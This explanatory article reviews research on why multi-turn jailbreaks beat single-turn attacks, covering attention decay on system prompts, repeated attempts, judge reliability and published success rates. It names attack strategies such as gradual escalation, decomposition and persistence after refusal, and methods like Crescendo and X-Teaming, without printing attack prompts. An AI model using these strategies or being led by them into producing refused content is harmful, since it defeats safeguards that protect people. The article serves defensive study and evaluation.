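# Why multi-turn jailbreaks succeed more often than single-turn attacks

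## How a chat model reads a conversation and learns to refuse

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a language model to produce content it normally refuses to give. Chat models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini refuse many harmful requests stated plainly in one message, but most comply more often when the user pursues the same aim over several messages in a conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study for the network equipment company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Attacks over several messages succeeded 1.7 to 8.5 times as often as single-message attacks, depending on the model. However, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 15 closed models and found that three models in Amazon's Nova family complied more often with single-message attacks.

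Researchers have offered different explanations for the gap, based on the text a chat model reads, how it weighs that text, and how it was trained to refuse.

### The transcript

A chat model keeps no memory of its own between one reply and the next. Each time the user sends a message, the surrounding software assembles a transcript and passes the whole of it to the model, which works through it and writes the next reply. The transcript opens with the system prompt, text in which the operator of the application tells the model how to behave. The user's messages and the model's own replies follow in order. One user message together with the reply to it makes a turn. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, write the input at turn *i* as

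$$[s,\ a_1,\ b_1,\ \ldots,\ a_{i-1},\ b_{i-1},\ a_i]$$

where *s* is the system prompt, each *a* a user message and each *b* a reply. The model's task is to produce *b<sub>i</sub>*.

Commercial services work the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs call Claude as stateless, so a program normally sends the full history with every request. OpenAI also describes its text-generation requests as independent and stateless. Anthropic is testing threads that hold the history on its servers for a few minutes so that programs don't have to resend old messages, but the model still reads the earlier turns.

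The model therefore receives its past replies as text, like everything else in the transcript. Anthropic even allows programs to supply replies that Claude never wrote. The system prompt is also text, although training teaches models to give it more authority than a user's message. On recent Claude models, an operator can add another system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the top.

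Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is all the text a model reads when it writes its next reply, and every model has a maximum context size. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's recent models, including the system prompt, every message and the reply in progress. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be about 2,500 pages. LLaMA2-7B, an older model in which Li and colleagues measured attention, had a limit of 4,096 tokens, or about ten pages.

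Conversations in Cisco's test of open-weight models averaged five to ten turns. Even at two pages a turn, ten turns would fill less than one per cent of a million-token window. Services sometimes shorten a transcript that grows too long by summarising its early part or dropping the oldest messages. This could in principle remove a safety instruction, but ten turns are far too few to require it with a current model.

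### How attention weighs the transcript

A model writes one token at a time. For every token in the context, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and refines it through a stack of layers. In the attention step, each token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel and add their results to the vector.

Within one head, three matrices of learned weights turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token represents the kind of information the head picks out at that position. A token's key determines how well it matches a query, and its value is the information it passes on if it does. The head takes the dot product of the current query *q* with the key *k<sub>j</sub>* of each of the *t* tokens so far, divides by the square root of the key's length *d*, and applies the softmax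 function:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp\left(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

The results are the attention weights, which are all positive and sum to one. The head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In a context of three tokens, a head with *d* = 4 divides each dot product by 2. If the dot products are 4, 2 and 0, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is therefore about two thirds of the first token's value, a quarter of the second's and a little of the third's. Adding a fourth token with a dot product of 2 changes the weights to 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. The first token still matches the query equally well, but its weight falls by a fifth because the weights must sum to one.

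The attention share of a stretch of text is the sum of the weights that fall on it. If the first token in the example were the whole system prompt, its share would have dropped from 0.67 to 0.53. Li and colleagues measured this share in a real model and found that it falls from turn to turn, which they call attention decay.

A smaller share of attention does not necessarily reduce the system prompt's effect proportionally, because the model's many attention heads distribute their weight differently. The system prompt also affects the vectors of the tokens that follow it, so some of its influence reaches the reply through later text.

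### Where a refusal can reside

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but it doesn't reliably refuse requests. Safety training comes next and is a form of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on more specific data. In one common version, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights until refusals become the likely continuation. In another, people or other models compare alternative replies to the same request, and training adjusts the weights to favor the kind they prefer. Both methods change the numbers in the model's matrices, including those that produce queries, keys and values, without adding a written rule. The model then uses the changed numbers to compute every token, and a user's messages cannot alter them.

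An operator can also put safety instructions in the system prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this separately from training in its catalogue of defences against adversarial use. Instructions take almost no effort to write or revise, whereas fine-tuning needs data and computing time. However, Li and colleagues note that prompting generally performs worse than fine-tuning. An instruction to refuse also works only on a model that has learned to follow instructions.

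The remaining option is a filter, a separate classifier that inspects the user's message, the model's reply or both, and can stop the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities, but only Fable 5 comes with safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model, although both reach the calling program under the same "refusal" code. Anyone who tests a commercial service from outside may therefore be measuring the model and its filter together. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a program can usually still get an answer to a declined request by sending it to another Claude model. NIST also warns that filters may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard.

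In studying multi-turn jailbreaks, it matters a good deal which of these defences failed. Li and colleagues studied instructions in the system prompt, such as an order to always answer in French. They let two copies of a chat model talk to each other for eight rounds and checked how well one of them still followed its prompt. Its compliance declined, and so did the share of its attention that went to the prompt. They cautioned that they had not shown that one decline caused the other. Even if fading attention were the whole cause, it would explain only the loss of an instruction that is in the transcript. A refusal learned in safety training has no tokens there, so it has no attention share to lose.

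Defences stored in the weights can also fail over several turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a version of Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8% on average. When the model faced automated multi-turn escalation, with 20 attacks for each of ten harmful aims, 54.2% of the attacks succeeded. That figure may be inaccurate, because the automatic scorers did not always apply the intended definition of success. The gap is still large, and a fading system prompt is not an obvious explanation for it, because the defence being tested was not in a prompt.

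The model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation and only the transcript changes, so whatever undoes a learned refusal has to work through the transcript. Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain kinds of input, and the refusal can fail if the model no longer recognises the input as one of those kinds. Attention might still contribute to this if added text drew attention away from the harmful request, or if the learned refusal relied partly on text near the start of the context. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Refusals can also fail for reasons that have little to do with how attention is distributed. The transcript may be unlike anything in the training data, the request may look harmless in context, or the earlier replies may make compliance the natural continuation.

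### What counts as a jailbreak, and as a success

NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack intended to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. "Direct" means the attacker is the model's user, rather than a third party who plants text in a document or web page the model will read. In a single-turn jailbreak, the attacker sends one message and gets one reply. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker tries to obtain refused content over several turns of one conversation and can adapt each message to the replies so far.

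Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, put this formally. At turn *t* the attacker sends a message *q<sub>t</sub>*, the model *M* returns a reply that depends on the history *H*, and both join the history:

$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(q_t, r_t)\}$$

An attack can succeed even if the early replies are harmless. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of these attacks, gives the usual criterion. A judge, either a person or another model, scores the output after each turn, and the attack succeeds if any score reaches a set threshold within the turn limit. One harmful reply in ten turns is enough, even if the other nine are refusals. The judge is there to measure the attack and does not protect the model. It may also see the whole conversation in cases where a deployed filter would see only the latest message.

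The attack success rate is the share of harmful aims for which a judge rules that the model produced the refused content, so it depends heavily on the judge. Zhang and colleagues ran one escalation attack against GPT-4o on a standard set of 159 harmful aims. The success rate was 86.8% according to the attack's own judge, but 17.6% when three different judges had to agree. Studies also differ in what they count. Chang and colleagues count disclosure of a confidential system prompt as a failure, but many jailbreak studies do not test for it. Conley and Chang count each attack separately, with an average of almost five per conversation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, does not directly compare published multi-turn rates because the studies use different harmful aims, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

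Multi-turn jailbreaks come in a few general types. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with acceptable requests and moves toward the harmful one in small steps. In decomposition, the attacker splits the goal into parts that look harmless separately, then combines the answers. In persistence after refusal, the attacker reframes a request the model has just declined and tries again. Many attacks mix these types, and some extend beyond one conversation. The review by Li and colleagues also covers attackers who explore several conversations in parallel or split a goal across unconnected sessions.

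The type of attack seems to matter less than the model attacked. Chang and colleagues found that gradual escalation succeeded 23.9% of the time against Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT and 92.7% against Mistral Large-2. For each of the eight models, the success rates of escalation, decomposition and persistence differed by less than 12 percentage points. Conley and Chang found a similar pattern in closed models. Average success rates for five types of attack ranged from 20% to 30%, but the gap between the strongest and weakest models on each type was about 80 points or more. The models differ in size and capability as well as in safety training, so the comparison does not identify what protects the better ones.

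Researchers have put forward five explanations for why conversations succeed where single messages fail, and more than one may be true at once:

1. A conversation gives the attacker more attempts, along with a look at each refusal before the next try.
2. As text accumulates, safety instructions or the harmful request itself lose attention share, and with it their influence on the reply.
3. Developers carry out safety training mostly on short exchanges, and the refusals it teaches transfer poorly to long ones.
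4. Harmful intent that an attacker spreads over several turns is hard to recognise, because no single message shows enough of it.
5. The model's own earlier replies act as a precedent, so that further compliance becomes the likely way for the conversation to go on.

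## How large the gap is, and how much of it comes from extra attempts

An attacker who can send five messages has up to five chances to succeed instead of one. Part of the gap between multi-turn and single-turn attacks probably comes from these extra chances alone, and published comparisons often ignore them. In 2024, for example, people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful aims, while strong defences had held automated single-turn attacks to success rates below 10%. *M2S* (2025), a paper on packing multi-turn attacks into single messages, cites this contrast as a sign of how effective multi-turn attacks are. However, the multi-turn attacks were also carried out by people rather than programs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the turns.

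### One attempt against five

Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, used the same attacker for single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Their program uses a language model, Grok-3-mini, to rewrite a harmful request, then sends it to the target model and passes the reply to a judge. Against Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, the program succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five.

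In the five-turn condition, the program sent up to five messages and stopped as soon as an attack succeeded. After a failure, it used the target's reply to write its next message. A refusal on the first turn therefore left up to four more tries, whereas a refusal in the single-turn condition ended the attack. A fairer comparison would give the single-turn attacker five tries at each aim, in separate conversations, but Reddy and colleagues did not run one.

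Some simple probability gives an idea of what the extra tries could contribute. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p* and no try affects the others. All *k* tries then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 10% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, even if the model is no more vulnerable on the tenth try than on the first.

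If each attempt succeeded at AutoAdv's single-turn rate of 35%, five independent attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.65<sup>5</sup>), slightly more than the 86% that Reddy and colleagues measured over five turns. They attribute the increase over a single turn to the attacker's ability to adapt, and suggest that longer exchanges weaken the model's defences. Both may be true, but repetition alone could have produced a similar number.

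### Why real attempts are not independent

Repetition could also have contributed much less than 88%, because some harmful aims are harder to achieve than others. If an attack succeeds 70% of the time on half the aims and never on the other half, its average for a single try is still 35%. Five tries would succeed on nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall. If AutoAdv's aims were like that, the other 36 points would have to come from adaptation or from the conversation itself. The two published rates are consistent with both cases.

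Attempts also aren't always independent. A slightly reworded request may fail for the same reason as the original. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals stay in its context, which might make it more likely to refuse again. But an attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next attempt, and can apply what they learned in a new conversation as well as in the same one.

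*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repeating an attack helps when the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries. Its dataset contains 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 harmful aims, with all of the user's messages written in advance. Each try sends the same messages, so only the randomness in the model's replies can change the outcome. Against a small DeepSeek model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 26.6% of the attacks succeeded on the first try, 66.5% within five tries and 77.9% within ten. If every try independently had a 26.6% chance of success, the rates would be 79% within five tries and 95% within ten.

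The shortfall was larger when Song and colleagues ran CoSafe, an older set of scripted attacks, against GPT-4.1-mini. The success rate rose from 55.2% on one try to only 66.3% within ten. If the tries had been independent, it would have risen above 99%. Evidently, some of those attacks work most of the time and others hardly ever. Even so, repetition alone nearly tripled the success rate on the DeepSeek model.

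### How budgets and judges change the results

The number of turns in an attack does not reliably show how many tries it took. Many attack programs can repeat a turn after a refusal, or abandon a conversation and start another, so an attack that ends after five turns may have taken many more than five exchanges with the model.

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to measure how much extra attempts matter. They ran five published attack methods on the same 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B. Under a generous budget, each method ran as originally designed, with up to 50 exchanges. Under a limited budget, each method had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not start over.

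They also scored the attacks in two ways. First they used each method's own judge, and then they counted only the successes on which three judges agreed. Two of these judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and the third rates harmfulness on a five-point scale. The success rates on GPT-4o, in per cent, were as follows:

| Method | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
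|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

ActorBreaker's success rate fell from 64.8% to 30.8% when the budget shrank. It can switch to a new approach when one fails, so it gains a lot from extra exchanges. X-Teaming can also restart, and Chain of Attack can go back and repeat earlier turns. Both lost at least 12 percentage points on every model. Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door changed much less. Crescendo's rate rose five points on GPT-4o, but this may be chance, because with 159 aims each rate has a margin of error of about seven points.

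Changing the judge had a larger effect. The success rate fell the most for Foot-in-the-Door, the attack behind the earlier GPT-4o example. Its own judge was lenient even compared with the other yes-or-no judge, which found less than half as many successes for the same method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed for a particular attack tend to overrate it.

Averaged over all 20 pairings of method and model, the success rate was 73% with a generous budget and the method's own judge. Cutting the budget reduced the average to 57%, requiring three judges to agree reduced it to 41%, and doing both reduced it to 33%. On the other three models, these rates remained under both controls:

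| Method | GPT-5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 18.3 | 63.5 | 45.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 11.3 | 40.3 | 34.6 |
| ActorBreaker | 10.7 | 17.6 | 18.9 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 7.6 | 28.9 | 22.6 |
| X-Teaming | 25.2 | 59.1 | 39.0 |

GPT-5, the only one of the four models released after 2024, was the hardest to attack. Chain of Attack's success rate on it fell from 81.1% in the original conditions to 11.3% under both controls. This attack originally had the highest rate on three of the four models, but under both controls it led on none. Even when Zhang and colleagues repeated whole attacks up to 15 times, they never achieved some of the aims.

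Extra attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed, but they also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, which is then its false success rate on harmless replies in a single-turn test. If it scored ten harmless replies in a conversation, and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them 40% of the time. A gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks could therefore appear even if the model never produced anything harmful.

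Requiring several judges to agree removes many of these errors, but it can also discard real successes. Song and colleagues checked two automatic judges against human verdicts. On replies from the DeepSeek model, the safety classifier Llama Guard agreed with people 77.2% of the time, but flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. A GPT judge flagged none of those, but it agreed with people only 13.4% of the time because it missed most of the harmful replies. On replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, however, the GPT judge agreed with people 88.6% of the time. The average of 33% in MT-JailBench may therefore be too low.

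In other cases, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of judge. When Song and colleagues ran the CoSafe attacks on GPT-5, the success rate was 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks only with each other. The drops under a limited budget indicate how much of these attacks' success comes from extra exchanges, but Zhang and colleagues did not give a single-turn attacker the same ten exchanges.

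### The same aims in one message and in several

To compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks, Song and colleagues grouped the attacks in MultiBreak by length, from two to six turns, and used a separate program to write single-turn attacks with the same aims as each group. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of turns. In the categories of harm where single-turn attacks did worst, six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

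This comparison favours the multi-turn attacks, because MultiBreak contains only attacks that had already worked. Song and colleagues tested candidates on four open-weight models and kept those that succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs. They describe no such selection for the single-turn attacks. An attack that has already worked on several models is likely to work on another, however many turns it has.

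A smaller test avoids this problem. Song and colleagues took 50 new harmful requests from another dataset and had their attack-writing models turn each one into longer conversations, with no further training. They then ran the original requests and the conversations against three small open-weight models, with these success rates in per cent:

| Target model | Original single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
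|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 16.8 |

The gap for conversations of two to six turns was between 3 and 13 points. Longer conversations did slightly better on two models and worse on the third. The messages were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not react to refusals, and each conversation ran only once. These limits remove most of the advantage that AutoAdv's attacker had in its five-turn condition.

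However, a rate of 8% on 50 requests means only four successes. The single messages were also requests taken unchanged from the dataset, while the conversations were written by models trained to write attacks. Some of the gap may therefore come from better attack writing rather than the number of turns.

### Where leading models stand

The broadest recent comparison for commercial models is the May 2026 report by Conley and Chang at Cisco. They ran 2,006 single-turn prompts on each of 15 closed models and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across them. They tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product might add. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. For the eight open-weight models in Cisco's earlier test, Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives a range of 25.86% to 92.78%.

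Rearranging the formula gives a rough check on what extra attempts could explain. If *p* is the single-turn rate and *P* the multi-turn rate, the number of independent tries needed to get from one to the other is

$$k = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to nine of the models, using the success rates from Conley and Chang:

| Model | Single-turn (%) | Multi-turn (%) | Independent tries needed |
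|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | – |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | – |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | – |

About ten tries or fewer would account for every increase in the table. Even GPT-5.4's ninefold rise would take only ten tries at 2.74% each, because when the chance per try is small, the overall chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of tries.

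Extra attempts don't explain the whole gap, though. If they did, the last column should be about the same for every model, because all of them faced the same procedure, but it ranges from two to ten. Repetition alone also would not reverse the order of two models, yet Gemini 3 Pro resisted single-turn attacks better than Grok with reasoning on, while the success rate of multi-turn attacks was 30 points higher for Gemini.

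The results for Amazon's Nova models are even harder to explain by the number of attempts. Multi-turn attacks on these models succeeded less often than single-turn attacks, and extra attempts should not make an attacker less successful. A likely reason is that the two tests used different prompts. Cisco's team chose its prompts partly because they were known to work well, and the Nova models may be unusually weak against the single-turn prompts.

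Another difficulty is that Conley and Chang's multi-turn rate counts attacks separately, even within one conversation. If each attack were a single message, this rate would not rise with repetition as the formula assumes, and the increases would need another explanation. But they describe an attack as an interactive attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, which suggests that an attack can include several messages.

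Other tests of the same models give different success rates. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo and X-Teaming on several of them with a limited budget and the five-point judge. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded 30.8% of the time and X-Teaming 3.1%, compared with Conley and Chang's 12.97%. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the two methods succeeded 62.9% and 40.3% of the time, compared with Cisco's 73.35%. In all three tests, the attacks succeeded less often against Claude than Gemini, but a single multi-turn success rate for either model is hard to interpret without knowing the method and judge.

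In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gave success rates of up to 88%. This matches the 88.30% in Cisco's May report for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, measured across many kinds of harmful request. In the same report, rates ranged from 11% to 16% for the Claude models and from 12% to 25% for the GPT models. The 88% is therefore probably not a success rate for biological weapons, or for any of the three chatbots in the story.

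Developers have published more recent evidence from their own safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall, but quicker to raise concerns about where a conversation was heading. Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, although Anthropic thought some of Opus 5's replies were too long and detailed in contexts where the aim was to reduce harm. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

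Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. If multi-turn failures were only repeated single-turn failures, it should have done worse on both tests. This is weak evidence that extra attempts don't explain the whole gap, because the two tests may not cover the same requests.

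OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human testers, including in high-severity cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. That description fits many multi-turn attacks, though it could also fit a long single message. Like Anthropic's results, OpenAI's compare a model with the company's own earlier ones, so they don't establish how large the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks is now.

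### What remains when attempts are equal

A fair test needs a single-turn attacker that can also learn from refusals. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) roughly does this. It gives each multi-turn method one conversation of at most five turns, and it gives one of the single-turn methods up to five tries. That single-turn method can revise its message after each reply, but the target never sees the earlier tries. Both attackers have a similar number of chances and similar feedback. If the multi-turn attacker still did better, the cause would have to be either the transcript the target reads or a difference in how well the two programs write attacks.

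Two other results compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks under nearly equal conditions. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, to produce attackers against a tool-using model. The attackers' success rate peaked at 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with up to three. The other result is Song and colleagues' test on 50 new requests. Across the two studies, the remaining gap is about 3 to 13 points, compared with 51 points in AutoAdv. Both used targets much less capable than today's leading models, and one concerned tool misuse, so the range may not hold for chat with a current Claude or GPT model.

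For those models, these measurements do not show how much of the gap comes from extra attempts. Conley and Chang used different prompts for their single-turn and multi-turn tests, and Zhang and colleagues tested no single-turn attacks. Extra attempts could account for most of the increase on some models, but they do not explain the large differences between models. Multi-turn attacks are still just as much of a risk in practice, because a real attacker can usually try as often as the service allows.

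## How attention to early safety instructions falls as a conversation grows

Extra attempts explain only part of the gap in success rates between multi-turn and single-turn attacks. Another possible cause is that an operator's safety instructions receive a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. This can explain a jailbreak only if the share falls over the length of a real conversation and the fall makes the model less likely to refuse.

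### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a system prompt takes up 200 tokens and an attention head gives every token in the context the same weight. The system prompt then gets 20% of the head's attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, and 1% in a context of 20,000 tokens.

Trained heads give different tokens different scores. If a head scores each token of the system prompt higher than the rest by Δ, a prompt of *P* tokens in a context of *n* tokens has the share

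$$s = \frac{P e^{\Delta}}{P e^{\Delta} + (n - P)}$$

Rearranging this gives the advantage the head needs in order to hold the share at *s*:

$$\Delta = \ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{n-P}{P}\right)$$

For the system prompt to keep 20% of the attention at 20,000 tokens, its scores must exceed those of the other tokens by ln(0.25 × 99), or about 3.2. The table gives the same calculation for other lengths. If each turn is about 800 tokens (two pages), the first four rows correspond to one, two, five and ten turns.

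| Tokens in context | Share with equal scores (%) | Advantage needed to keep 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 1,800 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
| 4,200 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 8,200 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 7.1 |

If all tokens have equal attention scores, the share of attention on the early safety instructions falls to about an eighth of its starting value in ten turns. But the score advantage the instructions need to keep their share grows only with the logarithm of the context length, by about 0.7 for each doubling of a long context. Training can easily produce differences of that size. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores for each query in Pythia-160m, a small open-weight model. The median rose from about 2 before training to 17 to 18 in the first three layers after training,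 and was higher still in the deep layers.

A trained model could therefore compensate for dilution, but to hold the system prompt's share of attention steady, it would have to increase the prompt's score advantage as the conversation grows. If a head always scored system-prompt tokens 3.2 higher than other tokens, the prompt would receive 86% of the head's attention at 1,000 tokens and 20% at 20,000. Some proposed forms of attention multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the context length, and Xiang expects these to preserve a prompt's influence for longer.

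Xiang also proved an upper limit on the share. If a head's scores never differ by more than *m*, a prompt of *P* tokens can have a share of at most *P*e<sup>*m*</sup>/*n*, so the share must fall towards zero as the context grows. With an *m* of 17, however, the limit for a 200-token prompt doesn't drop below 100% until the context reaches almost five billion tokens. The share therefore doesn't have to fall at the length of real conversations, and measurements are needed to find out whether it does.

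### Attention decay within and between replies

Li and colleagues made the first careful measurement of this effect in a chat model. They wrote 100 system prompts that told the model which language to reply in, which character to play, how to format an answer, how to respond to multiple-choice questions, or which facts to remember. To test whether the model still followed an instruction at a given turn, they replaced the user's message with a preset question and used a short program to score the answer from 0 to 1. For an instruction to reply in French, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

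Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with different system prompts held 200 eight-turn conversations. On average, as the copy under test drifted from its own prompt, it also began to follow the other copy's. It never saw that prompt, so it could only have picked it up from the other copy's messages. The drift also occurred when the other copy had no system prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed its instructions better, but its score for following them still dropped by 10%.

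For the attention measurement, Li and colleagues used the smaller LLaMA2-7B and followed one attention head through 12 conversations. They write the share of the system prompt, while the model is producing the token after position *t*, as

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where |*s*| is the number of tokens in the system prompt. Under simple dilution, π(*t*) would fall with every token, whoever wrote it. A 400-token reply that began in a context of 1,000 tokens would take a 200-token prompt from 20% to about 14%. In fact, π(*t*) stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply before the next one. The model's own words cost the system prompt very little attention, and most of the loss came with the arrival of a new message from the other side.

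This evidence comes from one of about a thousand attention heads in a model from 2023, so it may not be typical even of that model. Training may also make some difference. LLaMA2-7B-chat, which Meta produced by training LLaMA2-7B further on human feedback, gave its system prompt a larger share of attention than the original model did, but the share still fell from turn to turn.

### A geometric explanation

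Li and colleagues explain the flat stretches and the drops by the directions of the model's internal vectors. Earlier research had found that these vectors tend to occupy a narrow cone rather than spreading out evenly. Their explanation assumes that the system prompt's vectors lie close to a cone with few dimensions, and that every attention head turns a vector in the cone into another vector in the cone. Each vector the model computes next is a sum of these with positive weights, so it also stays in or near the cone. The tokens in the model's own reply therefore have vectors that point in similar directions to the system prompt's, and the prompt keeps its share of attention.

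A user's message comes from outside the model, so it can add vectors that point in new directions. The smallest cone containing all the vectors then widens, and the system prompt accounts for less of it. In the theory, this widening corresponds to the drop in attention to the system prompt between replies.

The proof simplifies the model by leaving out the layers between attention steps and the normalisation of vectors, and by using the last layer's output directly as the next token's vector. One result also assumes that the tokens in user messages point in random directions. After about 4*D* of these tokens, where *D* is the number of dimensions, the cone almost certainly fills the whole space. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so this would take about 33,000 tokens, eight times its context limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real messages aren't random, and that they compared the sizes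 of the cones without tracking how the vectors are distributed inside them. The theory explains the shape of the curve, but it gives no estimate of how much attention a given message will take away.

It also implies that a model could write at length without weakening its system prompt. Xiang's results suggest otherwise. He gave small models two different prompts, each followed by the same text, and measured how far apart the internal vectors remained as the text went on. The difference faded even though the text was a single passage with no change of speaker. In a preliminary run, it faded at nearly the same rate when the model had written the text itself. However, Xiang measured a prompt's effect on later vectors, whereas Li and colleagues measured attention weights.

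The trace lasted longer than simple dilution would suggest. With uniform attention, a prompt's share falls to about a tenth when the text after it becomes ten times as long. In the deeper layers of Xiang's trained models, the difference shrank roughly as *t*<sup>−0.6</sup>, so the same increase left about a quarter of it. This is partly because later tokens absorb information from the prompt and pass it on. The drop in attention to the prompt therefore overstates its loss of influence, at least in these models.

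### Restoring the lost attention

If a system prompt loses its effect because it loses attention, giving the attention back should restore the effect. Li and colleagues tried this with a method called split-softmax, which changes the weights after each head has computed them:

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(t)^k}{\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for tokens in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi(t)^k}{1-\pi(t)}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{for all other tokens} \end{cases}$$

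The exponent *k* lies between 0 and 1. The new weights still sum to one, and the system prompt's share rises from π to π<sup>*k*</sup>. With *k* = 0.5, for example, a share of 1% becomes 10% and a share of 20% becomes 45%. The share still declines as the conversation grows, but more slowly.

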